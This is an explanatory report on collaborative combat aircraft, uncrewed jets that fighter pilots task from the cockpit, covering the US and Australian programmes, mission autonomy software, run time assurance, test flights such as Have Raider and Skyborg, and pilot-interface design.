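# Fighter pilots directing collaborative combat aircraft from the cockpit

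## What collaborative combat aircraft are and what the pilot is asked to do

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed combat jets that fly much of a mission by themselves and take tasks from a person, usually in a crewed aircraft. The United States has ordered two designs into production, and Australia is trying to move a third from development into operational use. Pilots have long used "wingman" for the colleague who flies in support of a formation's leader. In these programmes the word means the uncrewed jet, and the colleague is called a "human wingman".

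A pilot flying an F-22, an American single-seat stealth fighter, might have custody of two wingmen, meaning she is currently responsible for them and has the right to give them jobs. She could use a touchscreen to mark a block of airspace 40 kilometres ahead and order them to patrol and search it. Tasking means giving a wingman a job like this without steering it. Onboard software called mission autonomy turns the order into a patrol pattern, with headings, speeds and sensor settings, while separate flight software keeps each jet stable and within its limits. The touchscreen is part of the pilot-vehicle interface, the displays and controls she uses to task the wingmen and see what they are doing.

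A few minutes later a new symbol appears on her display. One wingman's radar has detected an object, and software has combined the sensor reports into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The object is beyond visual range, so nobody will see it except through sensors. It is unidentified and flying fast toward the formation. The wingman is well placed to fire at it, but the F-22 is not.

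Someone now has to make the combat identification, which means deciding whether the track is hostile, friendly or neutral with enough confidence to act. If the track is identified as hostile, the pilot can give a weapon authorization, her decision that the wingman may fire. She can authorize a shot at this one target, or she may have already authorized shots at anything that met certain conditions in a certain area. She has perhaps a minute. If the data link fails before she answers, the wingman will be in lost link, unable to exchange messages with the person who has custody of it.

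### The work the pilot already has

The pilot already has other work to do during that minute. A fighter pilot in combat beyond visual range is doing several jobs at once, even without a wingman.

The pilot flies her aircraft. Automation has eased this task more than any other in the cockpit, but she still has to choose height, speed and heading, because they determine whose missiles reach farther. A missile launched from a high, fast aircraft starts with more energy and keeps it longer. Every burst of speed uses fuel that she needs to get home.

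She also manages sensors. A typical fighter radar covers about 60 degrees to either side of the nose, so the direction of the aircraft limits what she can find, and transmitting can give away her position. Other receivers warn her when another radar is illuminating her aircraft. In newer fighters, software merges much of this information into one picture, and her job shifts toward judging whether the picture is right.

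The pilots in a formation also have to agree over the radio which enemy aircraft each will target, or two of them will fire at the same one and leave another alone. They may also be talking to an airborne battle manager, a crew member on a radar or command aircraft who directs other aircraft but does not fly one. They all follow a tactical plan based on distance from the enemy. At one range they assign targets, at a shorter range they fire, and at a still shorter range they must turn away or accept that enemy missiles can reach them. If a missile is fired at a pilot, defeating it takes priority over the rest of the plan, and the pilot turns hard, dives, and releases decoys.

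Two aircraft flying head-on at high altitude, each at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, cover about 265 metres per second apiece and close at roughly 32 kilometres a minute. If the unknown track is 80 kilometres from the F-22, the two would meet in two and a half minutes. A wingman flying 40 kilometres ahead of the F-22 would meet the track in about 75 seconds, and an enemy missile could arrive well before that.

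Researchers use two measures, workload and situation awareness, to study how directing wingmen affects a pilot. Workload is the share of the pilot's mental capacity that current tasks take up. Situation awareness is knowing what is around her, what it means and what will happen next. Wingmen affect both, possibly in opposite directions. Their sensors can detect aircraft the pilot would otherwise have missed, but supervising the wingmen takes time she would have spent thinking about those aircraft.

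### What a radar-guided missile needs

The United States and Australia now have three CCA designs, and all three have fired the AIM-120, an American radar-guided missile, in tests. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) describes the most recent of the three to do so, a General Atomics jet. How the missile finds its target determines what a person has to know and when.

Before launch, the firing aircraft needs a track good enough to predict where the target is going. It loads the target's position and velocity into the missile. The target also has to be within range, which depends on how it moves. A target may be in range if it keeps approaching but out of range if it turns and flies away.

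The rocket motor burns for only seconds after launch, and the missile coasts the rest of the way. For most of a long flight it steers by its own motion sensors toward a predicted meeting point, and the launching side sends corrections over a data link as the target manoeuvres. A target at the speed above covers more than five kilometres in 20 seconds, so the prediction quickly becomes inaccurate if the corrections stop. Near the end, the missile switches on a small radar in its nose, finds the target and homes on it without further help. Until then, someone's sensor has to keep tracking the target, so pilots who have fired often turn partly aside, which slows their approach while keeping the target at the edge of the radar's view.

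The radar in the missile's nose homes on a reflection from an aircraft but does not establish whether that aircraft is hostile, so someone has to finish the combat identification before launch. A pilot who has second thoughts after launch can make a hit less likely by stopping the course corrections sent to the missile, but this no longer helps once the missile is homing by itself.

### Remote piloting, tasking and independent operation

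The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, is remotely piloted, normally by a ground crew in which one person flies it and another works its sensors. Remote piloting needs a dependable link and most of someone's attention, and a pilot in a single-seat fighter can't count on the link or spare the attention. In independent operation, the opposite extreme, software decides what to do without anyone assigning it tasks or approving its shots.

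CCA are meant to sit between these. The US Air Force plans for them to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with minimal direction from the crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Military Times (2026) reported that such teaming is meant to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority.

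"Tasking" can mean giving specific instructions or broad ones. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed MQ-20 jet to adjust its waypoints, perform tactical manoeuvres, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements. Moving a waypoint is close to steering, but an order to engage a threat leaves the software to work out the approach, geometry and timing, and the pilot may learn of those choices only as they happen. Asking who decides each part of a mission is therefore more useful than giving the aircraft a single label for its autonomy, since a wingman can choose its entire flight path and still need a person's command to release a weapon.

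### The programmes in December 2026

The US Air Force is furthest along in numbers. After earlier experiments such as Have Raider and Skyborg, it gave contracts in April 2024 to General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, and Anduril, a much younger defence company. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, moved from ground tests to flight tests during 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off in April 2026, and its test flights stopped for about six weeks until the company had a software fix. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts for both designs, which together make up what it calls Increment 1. The production aircraft drop the Y, which marks a prototype. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the crash played no part in the decision to buy two types, and that the contracts cover the first three lots without a fixed split between the companies.

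The FQ-42, or Vengeance, has an internal weapons bay, which keeps its radar signature low when it is armed. The FQ-44, or Fury, carries weapons only under its wings and was developed from a design for an uncrewed opponent in pilot training, as Rogoway notes. Anduril's Ohio factory produced its first YFQ-44A in late July, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026).

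The planned quantities changed within the year. In June, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, which reported his remarks, also put the eventual fleet at about 1,000. By September, Meink told a conference that the goal was at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If the first figure is about right, reaching 500 would take some 350 more aircraft in two or three years, a steep increase for a programme that has requested $996.5 million for 2027 to begin buying them. A second increment, perhaps with quite different aircraft, is still in its concept phase. That phase could end by May 2027, and up to six designs could go forward, according to Novelly's *Up to six designs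 could move ahead* (2026).

The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. It has a pool of six software suppliers and has paid three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to compete through the first six-month round. It expects to choose one primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The airframes are therefore in production before the Air Force has chosen whose software will interpret a pilot's orders, and test results with one supplier's software may not apply to the software that squadrons eventually get.

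F-22 pilots will be the first to direct these aircraft from the air. The Air Force calls the F-22 its "threshold platform" for CCA, and in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The F-35 and the future F-47 should follow. It is unclear how many wingmen one person will direct. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) cites past suggestions of three to eight per crewed fighter and puts the start of service around the end of the decade.

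The US Navy is years behind the Air Force. On 31 August 2026 it asked companies for ideas for a carrier-capable aircraft that they could demonstrate and certify within three years of a contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones* (2026). The Marine Corps has been working with the manufacturer Kratos on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a smaller jet that can take off from a truck with rocket assistance. Aviation A2Z (2026) counted at least five Marine variants in development, with an emphasis on electronic warfare. Trevithick reports that the three services are coordinating their control systems so that an Air Force pilot could hand control of a drone to a Navy or Marine operator in flight.

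Australia's aircraft is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, made by Boeing's Australian subsidiary. In December 2025, the day after a Ghost Bat engaged a target drone with a live missile, the government announced about AUD1.4 billion (US$929 million) in further funding for six operational aircraft of the current Block 2 version and a prototype of an enhanced Block 3. Boeing had by then produced eight aircraft and had three more Block 2s in final production or testing, with an operational capability planned by 2028, according to Kadidal (2025), in *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force sent F-15EX fighters to Kadena in Japan, partly to test teaming with an MQ-28.

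### Why air forces want wingmen, and the question about weapons

The usual argument for collaborative combat aircraft is that more aircraft in the air means more missiles, more sensors and more targets for the enemy to deal with. American industry built fewer than 200 F-22s and closed the production line more than a decade ago, and each F-22 normally carries six AIM-120 missiles internally. Officials also worry about missile capacity, a shortage of pilots and the losses of a long war against an opponent such as China, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026).

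The Air Force can plan to buy collaborative combat aircraft in large numbers because of their lower cost. Its target is about a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million per aircraft. The actual price is classified, but officials say they are meeting or beating the target. The aircraft are still too expensive to lose lightly, but a commander can send one where losing a crewed fighter and its pilot would be unacceptable. The pilot directing the uncrewed aircraft can stay farther back while it goes forward to search or shoot.

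Uncrewed wingmen only partly reduce the need for pilots. Any human judgement their missions require has to come from someone elsewhere, who under the current plan is a pilot busy with her own fight. For most tasks that may not matter much. If a wingman patrols the wrong block of airspace, the pilot can send it back, but she may not be able to correct the mistake if it fires a missile at the wrong aircraft.

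The US Air Force says a person stays in charge of weapons. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in July 2026, the service stressed that the test kept human oversight of weapon release. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Precise execution is necessary, but it shows only that the aircraft and its data link work. The aircraft would execute a command just as precisely if the pilot had misread the display, or had approved the shot because there was no time to do anything else.

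Some of the people buying the aircraft share the worry. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference that choosing what to shoot has to become a largely intuitive decision for the person in the fight, and that "we risk drowning people in the data". Intuitive decisions are quick, and the pilot in the imagined sortie needs to decide quickly. But if software has gathered the evidence, labelled the track hostile and offered her a button, she could press it easily and still be unable to spot a wrong label in the minute she has.

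## How a wingman turns an order into flight

Suppose the F-22 pilot orders one of her two wingmen to "patrol here and intercept what enters". The wingman may then fly for an hour on that single order, with software choosing nearly every turn.

In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot gave an MQ-20 commands similar to this order. She sent them over a tactical data link, and the MQ-20 sent messages back. Its software used the MQ-20's own sensors to make decisions while carrying out her commands, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026). The company has used the MQ-20 as a stand-in for a CCA for more than five years. The suppliers don't publish their tactical code, but open standards and earlier test programmes make the main steps between order and flight fairly clear.

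### One order, from message to manoeuvre

The pilot-vehicle interface first turns her touches on the screen into a structured message. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)* is a standard set of such messages for sending mission-level commands between machines. For this order, the message would have to include the corners of the block, its floor and ceiling, the patrol task, and the condition for switching from patrolling to intercepting. When the wingman acknowledges the message, the pilot knows that it arrived but not yet whether the wingman can do the job.

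Before the wingman carries out an order, its software runs a set of checks. The aircraft needs enough fuel to reach its assigned airspace, stay there and get home. Its route must not cross a geofence, a boundary that engineers or commanders have set in the software. If the order fails a check, the software can refuse it or offer a changed version. Either way, the pilot has to return to a task she thought she had finished.

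Mission autonomy then builds the plan. A patrol might be an oval track, with the long legs pointing the radar toward the likely threat. An intercept takes more work, because the software has to find a point that both aircraft can reach at the same moment. It solves |**r** + **v***t*| = *st* for the time *t*, where **r** is the contact's position relative to the wingman, **v** is the contact's velocity and *s* is the wingman's speed. Suppose a contact appears 60 kilometres north of the wingman, flying south-east, and both aircraft move at 265 metres per second. They would meet after 160 seconds, with the wingman flying north-east for about 42 kilometres. If the wingman kept its nose on the contact instead, it would end up behind it and couldn't catch up at equal speed. A real intercept aims for a useful position near the target, such as a place from which to look at it or shoot at it, and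 the software has to recalculate whenever the contact turns.

The flight software receives the plan as headings, altitudes and speeds, and follows it by adjusting the control surfaces and throttle many times a second, much as an autopilot does. Meanwhile, the wingman sends the pilot its position, fuel level, stage of the task and any new tracks.

Pilots have to leave some questions until after landing, such as why the wingman broke off its patrol when it did. A human wingman could explain that in the debriefing. For CCA debriefings, MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing an AI assistant called ARCADE with the Experimental Operations Unit, the Air Force squadron working out how to use the aircraft.

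### Why mission autonomy and flight safety are separate

Engineers can test an autopilot against a fairly complete list of requirements because the physics of the aircraft stays the same from one war to the next. Software that chooses tactics is harder to test, because tactics change and the software may include neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can yet prove correct in every situation. One answer is run time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the complicated one's output and overrides it when safety requires. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems. Its examples are two automatic systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground or each other. In both, a human pilot flies the mission and the monitor takes over only to prevent a collision. The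 ground-collision system waits until after the point where a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it rarely interrupts a manoeuvre the pilot intended.

A control barrier function is one mathematical form of such a monitor. Let *h* be the distance to a geofence. The monitor accepts only commands that keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −α*h*, where α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 0.05 per second, an aircraft 10 kilometres from the fence may approach it at up to 500 metres per second, so a jet flying at 265 metres per second is unrestricted. The rule starts to limit that jet 5.3 kilometres from the fence. At one kilometre, the jet may approach at only 50 metres per second, so at that speed of flight it must be travelling almost parallel to the fence. This version ignores limits on how quickly a jet can turn, so a real jet has to start turning earlier. *Safety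 Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) brought control barrier functions to VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments.

Keeping mission software separate from safety-critical code can also save the US Air Force time. Changing safety-critical code can mean reassessing whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and a squadron that needs a new tactic may not have time for that. In July 2026 the service published its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned description of how mission autonomy connects to an aircraft and what information passes between them. The separation allows rapid changes to mission software "without impacting airworthiness", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

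The other motive is commercial, because if the company that built the jet also owned the only software that could fly its missions, the Air Force would have to go back to that company for every improvement and pay whatever it asked. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter purchases, argued for a standard in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, saying that the best algorithms should be able to run on any compliant aircraft, whoever wrote them. There is some evidence from laboratory work that the standard saves time. Taylor (2025) reports in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* that, according to Colonel John Dayton, replacing a human-machine interface there once took four months and now takes under five hours.

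A common interface does not guarantee that wingmen will behave alike, however. Two suppliers' programs could both accept the message "patrol" but fly different patterns, or chase an intruder for different distances before turning back. A pilot used to one program would have to learn what to expect from the other. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, also lists the ability to send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at once as an advantage. A mistake in one of those behaviours would spread just as fast. The flight-safety layer would be unlikely to catch it, because a wingman can intercept the wrong aircraft while staying within its limits on speed, height and turn.

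### Have Raider: an F-16 in the wingman's place

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin tried out much of this sequence before any CCA existed. In two test series called Have Raider, they used VISTA as a stand-in for an uncrewed combat aircraft.

Have Raider I, in 2015, dealt mainly with flying. VISTA flew in formation with a lead aircraft, left to carry out a ground attack, and then rejoined the leader. The system included automatic collision avoidance, according to Lockheed Martin (2017). The leader was an ordinary crewed F-16, and the test team tried several ways for its pilot to give orders. The pilot could control VISTA directly through the cockpit's existing controls or choose a preplanned mission for it, company managers said in a trade report preserved in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Lockheed’s Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman* (2017). The team also programmed VISTA to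 respond to a wing flash, a quick roll and return that pilots use to signal without the radio. Depending on the phase of the mission, VISTA would take the roll as an order to move from a wide formation to a closer one.

The Have Raider II tests, held over two weeks in March 2017, moved mission planning onto the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's programme manager said planning had tended to stay on a ground station until then. VISTA planned a ground-attack mission in which it was one of the participants, ranking the tasks by the operator's priorities and the aircraft and weapons available. When a new ground threat appeared, the software replanned the route to reduce exposure to it. The team also tested what happened when a type of weapon became unavailable or communications failed.

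The engineers put all of this planning software on an extra processor, which exchanged data with VISTA's flight-control computer through a gateway. A-GRA later standardised recognisably the same arrangement. Have Raider II also used UCI messages and the Air Force's Open Mission Systems standard. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* notes that today's reference architecture for mission systems has since absorbed Open Mission Systems.

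The tests were further from a working wingman than the results suggest. Lockheed Martin's release describes VISTA as a surrogate for an uncrewed aircraft and doesn't mention who was aboard, but VISTA is a two-seat jet that flies with a safety pilot, so there were almost certainly people in the cockpit who could take over. VISTA flew in formation with a real fighter, but in the second series, when it replanned its route, the lead aircraft was a simulation on the ground. The tests therefore didn't include a wingman replanning its route with a crewed aircraft nearby.

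### Skyborg: the same software in different aircraft

Skyborg, the Air Force Research Laboratory's next large effort, moved the software from the F-16 to uncrewed aircraft. Its main component was the autonomy core system, a government-owned program that could fly, navigate and communicate. Engineers could add other skills later.

The core first flew on 29 April 2021 in Florida, aboard a UTAP-22 Mako, a small jet made by Kratos. The flight lasted two hours and ten minutes. The software followed navigation commands, stayed within geofences and the aircraft's flight limits, and made coordinated manoeuvres, while people watched from stations in the air and on the ground, according to Space War's *Skyborg ACS has successful first flight*. Scott (2021) counted three flights by 5 May.

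On 24 June the same software release flew an MQ-20 in California for two and a half hours. The two jets come from different manufacturers and differ greatly in size, so this was good evidence that the software could handle basic flying on different aircraft. The test was cautious, with a safety pilot getting the MQ-20 into steady, level flight before handing over. The software then demonstrated what the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* called basic flight autonomy behaviours. The flight took place during a large exercise, but the laboratory left direct teaming with crewed aircraft to later events.

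The MQ-20 carried over from Skyborg to the CCA programme as a test aircraft, and the Air Force office for fighters and advanced aircraft, which had helped lead Skyborg, now runs CCA. CCA also kept the idea of portable software, but the government's role changed. It owned the autonomy core in Skyborg, whereas for CCA it owns the interface and buys competing mission autonomy from companies.

### Rival software on the new jets

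The competitors had already practised on other aircraft. In February 2025, an MQ-20 test flight checked that Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, worked through the A-GRA interfaces, and in a later trial the MQ-20 scored its first simulated air-to-air kill, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). In December 2025, Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, jets the US Navy normally uses as targets, over a Californian sea range. The exercise also included a virtual F-18 and computer-generated opponents, according to Shield AI's account in ASDNews (2026).

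In February 2026 the Air Force announced the first pairings of software and CCA prototypes, with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flying the YFQ-42A and Hivemind flying the YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. Hivemind's first YFQ-44A flight, over the Mojave Desert, completed every test point needed to show that the software and the aircraft worked together, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). On another flight, the YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from Hivemind to Lattice, Anduril's own software. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft made a similar switch, flying patrol and engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind before returning to the company's Prism software.

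Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commanded the Experimental Operations Unit, called this software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The comparison fits the division between aircraft and tactics, but is less apt for the mid-flight swap, because the wingman's "pilot" could change while the jet looked the same on the F-22 pilot's display.

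Anduril's February statement, reproduced in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), listed flights with several CCAs and with crewed fighters among the tests still to come. The first of these tests took place on 26 October 2026, when Hivemind flew two FQ-44As in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range, and was made public on 9 November. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *FQ-44A Fury* that the jets made coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range while an operator on the ground gave general instructions without steering them continuously. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, described the manoeuvres as counter-air tactics, which are used to fight other aircraft.

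The example order is much harder to carry out with two wingmen. If two intruders enter the block, the wingmen have to divide them up, as human pilots do over the radio, and stay clear of each other while they turn. If the software can do this reliably, the pilot can give the pair one order without discussing how to divide the intruders. The October flight is the best public evidence that the software can do this on these aircraft, but the operator was on the ground, so the flight did not test whether a fighter pilot could keep up with what the pair was doing.

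### Intercepting a real aircraft with a real sensor

The "intercept what enters" half of the order depends on sensor data, and for years AI pilots mostly received simulated targets. In April 2026, VISTA, which the Air Force renamed the X-62A in 2021, used sensor data from a real target. It carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a T-38, a crewed training jet, and passed the data to an AI agent, software that chose the X-62A's manoeuvres. The agent flew 27 intercepts across eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

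An infrared sensor measures a target's direction precisely but can't directly measure its range, so software has to estimate the range, for example from how the direction changes as its own aircraft manoeuvres. Real measurements also have noise and gaps, which a simulated target can leave out. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the worked order than a flight against computer-generated aircraft would be. An intercept here meant reaching a tactical position near the T-38 and did not include deciding whether it was an enemy.

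The X-62A still had people aboard, including a research director and a squadron commander on one flight (DefenseScoop, 2026, caption). In the same month, the Air Force used the jet to test stronger safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

### Where execution breaks

**Ambiguous orders.** "Intercept" can mean flying close enough to look at an aircraft, following it, or getting into position to shoot it down. "What enters" could include a damaged friendly fighter returning through the block with a broken radio. The pilot's order also doesn't say how long to chase an intruder that crosses one corner and leaves. Human wingmen fill such gaps from training, the briefing and knowing their leader, while software uses defaults that a pilot under pressure may have forgotten or never known. Have Raider's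 wing flash is a small example of the same problem. Its meaning depended on the mission phase, so it would work only if the pilot and the software agreed on the phase, and a pilot might also roll her aircraft for some other reason.

When sensor reports on a target stop arriving, software can still extend its track by assuming that the target flies straight on. If a target at 265 metres per second starts turning with a sideways acceleration of three times gravity, the predicted position is wrong by about 1.4 kilometres after 10 seconds and by about 5 kilometres after 20. A wingman 40 kilometres away could probably find the target again, since a 5-kilometre error at that distance is only about 7 degrees. From 10 kilometres away, the same error is closer to 27 degrees, and the wingman may be searching in the wrong place while its symbol on the F-22's display still looks normal. If a second aircraft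 is near the predicted position, the software could also attach the old track, with its old identity, to that aircraft.

Designers of automated formation flying must make assumptions about how the leader will fly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural-network wingman, required safety only when the lead aircraft kept to "reasonable" speeds, turns and heights. A safety pilot was to take over if other traffic came close. Those rules are sensible for a first test, but a pilot dodging a missile won't keep to such limits, and a CCA has no safety pilot on board. If her position reports reach the wingman two seconds late while she turns at 7 g, a prediction that assumes she flew straight will be off by about 140 metres. That error could cause a collision in close formation, though it hardly matters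 for an intercept 40 kilometres away.

A real aircraft may also respond differently from the simulation in which its software was trained. Defence Industry Europe reports that in another X-62A project, students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew missile-evading AI agents through more than 100 test points. The students also gave feedback on programs that measured how closely the flights matched the simulations. A warning that the two are diverging would be useful in combat as well, but the wingman would need a safe way to respond.

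### Staying clear of crewed aircraft

Even without an enemy, it is difficult to keep a wingman from colliding with friendly aircraft. In 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon of the US Marine Corps said the service still had "a lot to learn" about flying a CCA next to an F-35 without a collision, as quoted in TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*. The same article notes that when the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, the two aircraft exchanged data throughout, so the AI didn't have to find the F-16 with its own sensors. In a war, friendly aircraft may stop transmitting to avoid detection, and the wingman would then lose the data it uses to keep clear of them.

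Civil aviation's automatic systems for detecting and avoiding other traffic mostly serve orderly, controlled airspace, whereas fighters fly close together on purpose. In *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024) proposed ways to measure whether a wingman keeps a comfortable distance. One records the smallest gap during a mission. Another counts the moments when the aircraft are within 0.5 nautical miles (926 metres) of each other, or when the time to a possible collision, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed, is too short.

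The time-based part seems more useful. Two jets meeting head-on at 265 metres per second each would close a 926-metre gap in under two seconds, so an alarm at that distance would come far too late. Two jets flying side by side in close formation would set it off constantly, even though they might be safe. Dantas and colleagues planned to compare their measures with the judgements of military pilots in a simulator, which would help to show what distance a pilot can accept when she is too busy to watch her wingman.

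Testing has progressed since Brannon's remarks. Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that an FQ-42A was flying with Air Force fighters by September 2026, though teaming trials had not yet begun. The October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A came a few weeks later.

### What a planned demonstration leaves out

Test teams plan flights in detail to protect the crew and to be able to tell why something went wrong. The 2022 hazard analysis called for planning every scenario, scripting some of them, and running each one in simulation before take-off. This preparation also removes many of the conditions under which a wingman is most likely to fail. During a test, the people giving orders know which orders the software accepts, the other aircraft in the area belong to the test, and somebody can call a halt.

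The sample is also small. Even an agent that fails one time in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in 27 straight intercepts, the X-62A's record if every intercept succeeded and each was an independent trial. That estimate applies only to targets and conditions like those in the test, and the flights provide much less evidence about an opponent who jams the sensor or turns away at the worst moment. Companies also choose which flights to announce, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of public successes.

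A larger exercise can remove some of this protection, because more people are flying to their own plans. In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force of other aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit had said in September that it would be the first live run of the full chain of steps, on a small scale, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Bartlett wanted to find out, among other things, whether the radio and the "target" button work properly.

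## Cockpit interfaces that have been flown

Pressing the "target" button that Bartlett wanted to check is one of the last steps in giving an order. The pilot first has to choose a wingman and a track, and know whether that wingman can do the job. The pilot-vehicle interface has to let her do this while she flies and fights. Test pilots have mostly used touchscreen tablets so far, although some of their developers doubt that tablets suit a single-seat fighter in combat.

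### What an order contains

An order has five main parts: the task, the place or target, the wingman assigned to it, the timing, and any limits. For the patrol in the earlier example, the pilot might choose "patrol and intercept", mark the block of airspace, pick the wingman with more fuel, tell it to stay for 30 minutes, and forbid it to chase anything past the block's northern edge.

Choosing which wingman to send at each target gets harder as the numbers grow. A pilot can pair two wingmen with two targets in only two ways, but eight wingmen with eight targets in 40,320 ways. A pilot with eight wingmen would therefore have to leave the pairing to software and state only what she wants from the group.

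Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which the German armed forces run, have studied how fighter pilots can give orders to unmanned aircraft from the cockpit. In *Meaningful Guidance of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Dudek and Schulte (2022) held that the pilot and the software must understand a task in the same way, and proposed a scheme for defining tasks. They concluded that an order needs to cover both the task and how the aircraft should divide it among themselves.

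Marius Dudek then built a working system in the university's fighter simulator for his doctoral thesis. The pilot can give a short order, and the software can complete it by working out the type of task and what would count as success. The interface also has a place for managing guidelines. This seems a sensible place for limits that always apply, such as "don't cross the border", because a pilot who had to repeat them with every order would eventually forget.

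However, short orders make words such as "intercept" more ambiguous. Touching an enemy radar's symbol could mean that a wingman should look at the radar, jam it or attack it. The pilot needs to see the completed order before the wingman acts on it, at least for tasks that could lead to a shot.

### What the pilot needs to see in return

The interface should distinguish between orders the tablet has sent, orders the wingman has received and orders it has accepted. If the wingman refuses an order, the pilot needs a reason short enough to read at a glance, such as "not enough fuel". After that, she needs to see the wingman's progress, remaining fuel and weapons. Fuel is probably more useful to her as time than as weight, because she can understand "12 minutes left on patrol" without doing any arithmetic.

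The pilot also needs to know what the wingman is planned to do next. A wingman that turns away from a threat might be retreating or moving into a better position to attack, and its symbol would look the same either way. A line showing its planned path would help. Dudek and Schulte wanted the software to include an explanation component for this sort of feedback.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display meant to limit how much a pilot with eight drones has to read. The three researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, developed the design with fighter pilots. In this concept, planning software proposes a plan for the whole group, and the pilot supervises it, changes it or chooses between alternatives.

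The display always shows an estimated chance of mission success. Under it are two more percentages, one for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and one for its risk. Icons cover factors such as timing, resource use and danger to the pilot's own aircraft. They are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Selecting the timing icon, for example, opens a timeline of every drone's tasks. In one scenario, a missile launcher appears near the runway of an airfield that the drones are about to attack. The success estimate drops, and the software shows two new plans beside the old one.

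One of the example displays shows 60% compliance with objectives, 80% risk and a 40% chance of success. The 40% could be a simple average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If so, a plan with 20% compliance and 40% risk would also score 40%. The pilot couldn't distinguish a riskier plan with higher compliance from a safer one with lower compliance by the chance of success alone, so the designers have good reason to keep the other two percentages in view. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots, but earlier simulator studies with airline and drone pilots had supported the general approach.

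### Tablets, built-in displays, switches, voice and gaze

A tablet is the quickest interface to add to an existing fighter, because engineers can change its software without rewriting the software for the aircraft's own displays. The pilot can strap it to her thigh, but then she has to look down to use it. If an order takes six seconds to give, an aircraft approaching head-on at the speeds used earlier comes about 3.2 kilometres closer while she is looking down.

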